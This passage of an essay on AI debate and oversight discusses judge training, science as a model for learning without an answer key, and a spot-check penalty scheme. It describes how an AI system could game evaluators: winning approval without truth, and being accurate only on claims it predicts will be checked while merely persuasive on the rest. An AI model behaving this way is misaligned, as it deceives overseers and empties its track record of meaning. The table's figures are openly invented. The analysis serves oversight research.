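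An informal trial like this can't refute their hope, but it shows where a general skill might stop working. Practice at spotting contradictions would not have helped someone who had misunderstood the question. Kahneman and Klein's view that experts are often good at only part of their job also suggests such a limit.

Researchers could test the idea by training judges on debates about law, then testing them on chemistry with and without debates. The figures below are invented.

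| Judges | Chemistry questions alone | Chemistry questions with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55% | 65% |
| Trained on law | 55% | 72% |

This pattern would support Irving and Askell, because training would have made judges better at using a debate but no better at chemistry. If the trained judges also scored 62% without a debate, training might only have made them more careful or better at guessing how test questions work. Success in chemistry would not show that the skill carries over to questions no chemist can answer, but it would be more reasonable to expect this if the skill had already carried over to many very different subjects.

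### How science manages without an answer key

Some AI safety researchers take encouragement from the history of science, because scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody knew beforehand and no authority could confirm. Experiments and working inventions expose some false ideas. Investors can reward a good idea before it is proven, because they pay for what they expect to happen. Many scientists also spend years on a problem because they care about the answer, and share what they find even when they fail.

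These researchers trust peer review less. Many published findings have failed when other teams repeated the experiments, which suggests that people who write to satisfy reviewers can converge on results that impress reviewers without being true. Training an AI system to win a judge's approval has the same weakness, with or without a debate. On this view, an organiser should rely less on evaluators' verdicts and look for AI equivalents of the other mechanisms, such as rewarding a system for arguments that improve forecasts of later outcomes.

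The history of science is good evidence that a community can learn things its members could not check at the start. It is weaker evidence that individual evaluators can do so, because individual scientists' judgement was often wrong until an experiment corrected it. The community also sometimes needed decades, while a company may want a verdict on its new model within weeks.

Critics reply that the argument leaves out philosophy, including the ethical questions on which people may want an AI system's advice. Neither experiments nor investors' profits can show that a moral theory is right. If peer review is also unreliable, the only safeguard left is the good faith of whoever does the work, and an AI system's good faith is part of what evaluators were supposed to establish. The critics worry that most people, including those who run companies and governments, could come to see AI systems as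 wise about such questions when they are not. Some former researchers add that science also depends on recruiting unusually honest people, and that its incentives make them less honest over time.

One proposal, so far untested, is to let a small number of checkable claims discipline all the others. If a system gains 1 point whenever evaluators approve a claim, and a full check of 5% of claims catches every false one it examines, a false claim that would fool the evaluators has an expected value of

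0.95 − 0.05*L*

where *L* is the penalty for being caught. This is negative if *L* is more than 19, so the system would do better to stay silent than to make the claim. With checks on 1% of claims, the penalty would have to exceed 99.

The calculation works only if the system can't predict which claims somebody might check. If it can, it has an incentive to be accurate about those and merely persuasive about the rest. Its record would then be excellent but useless as evidence about the claims nobody checks. The system can always predict that its answer to a moral question won't be checked, and since the chance of a check is zero, even a very large penalty for inaccuracy would not deter it.
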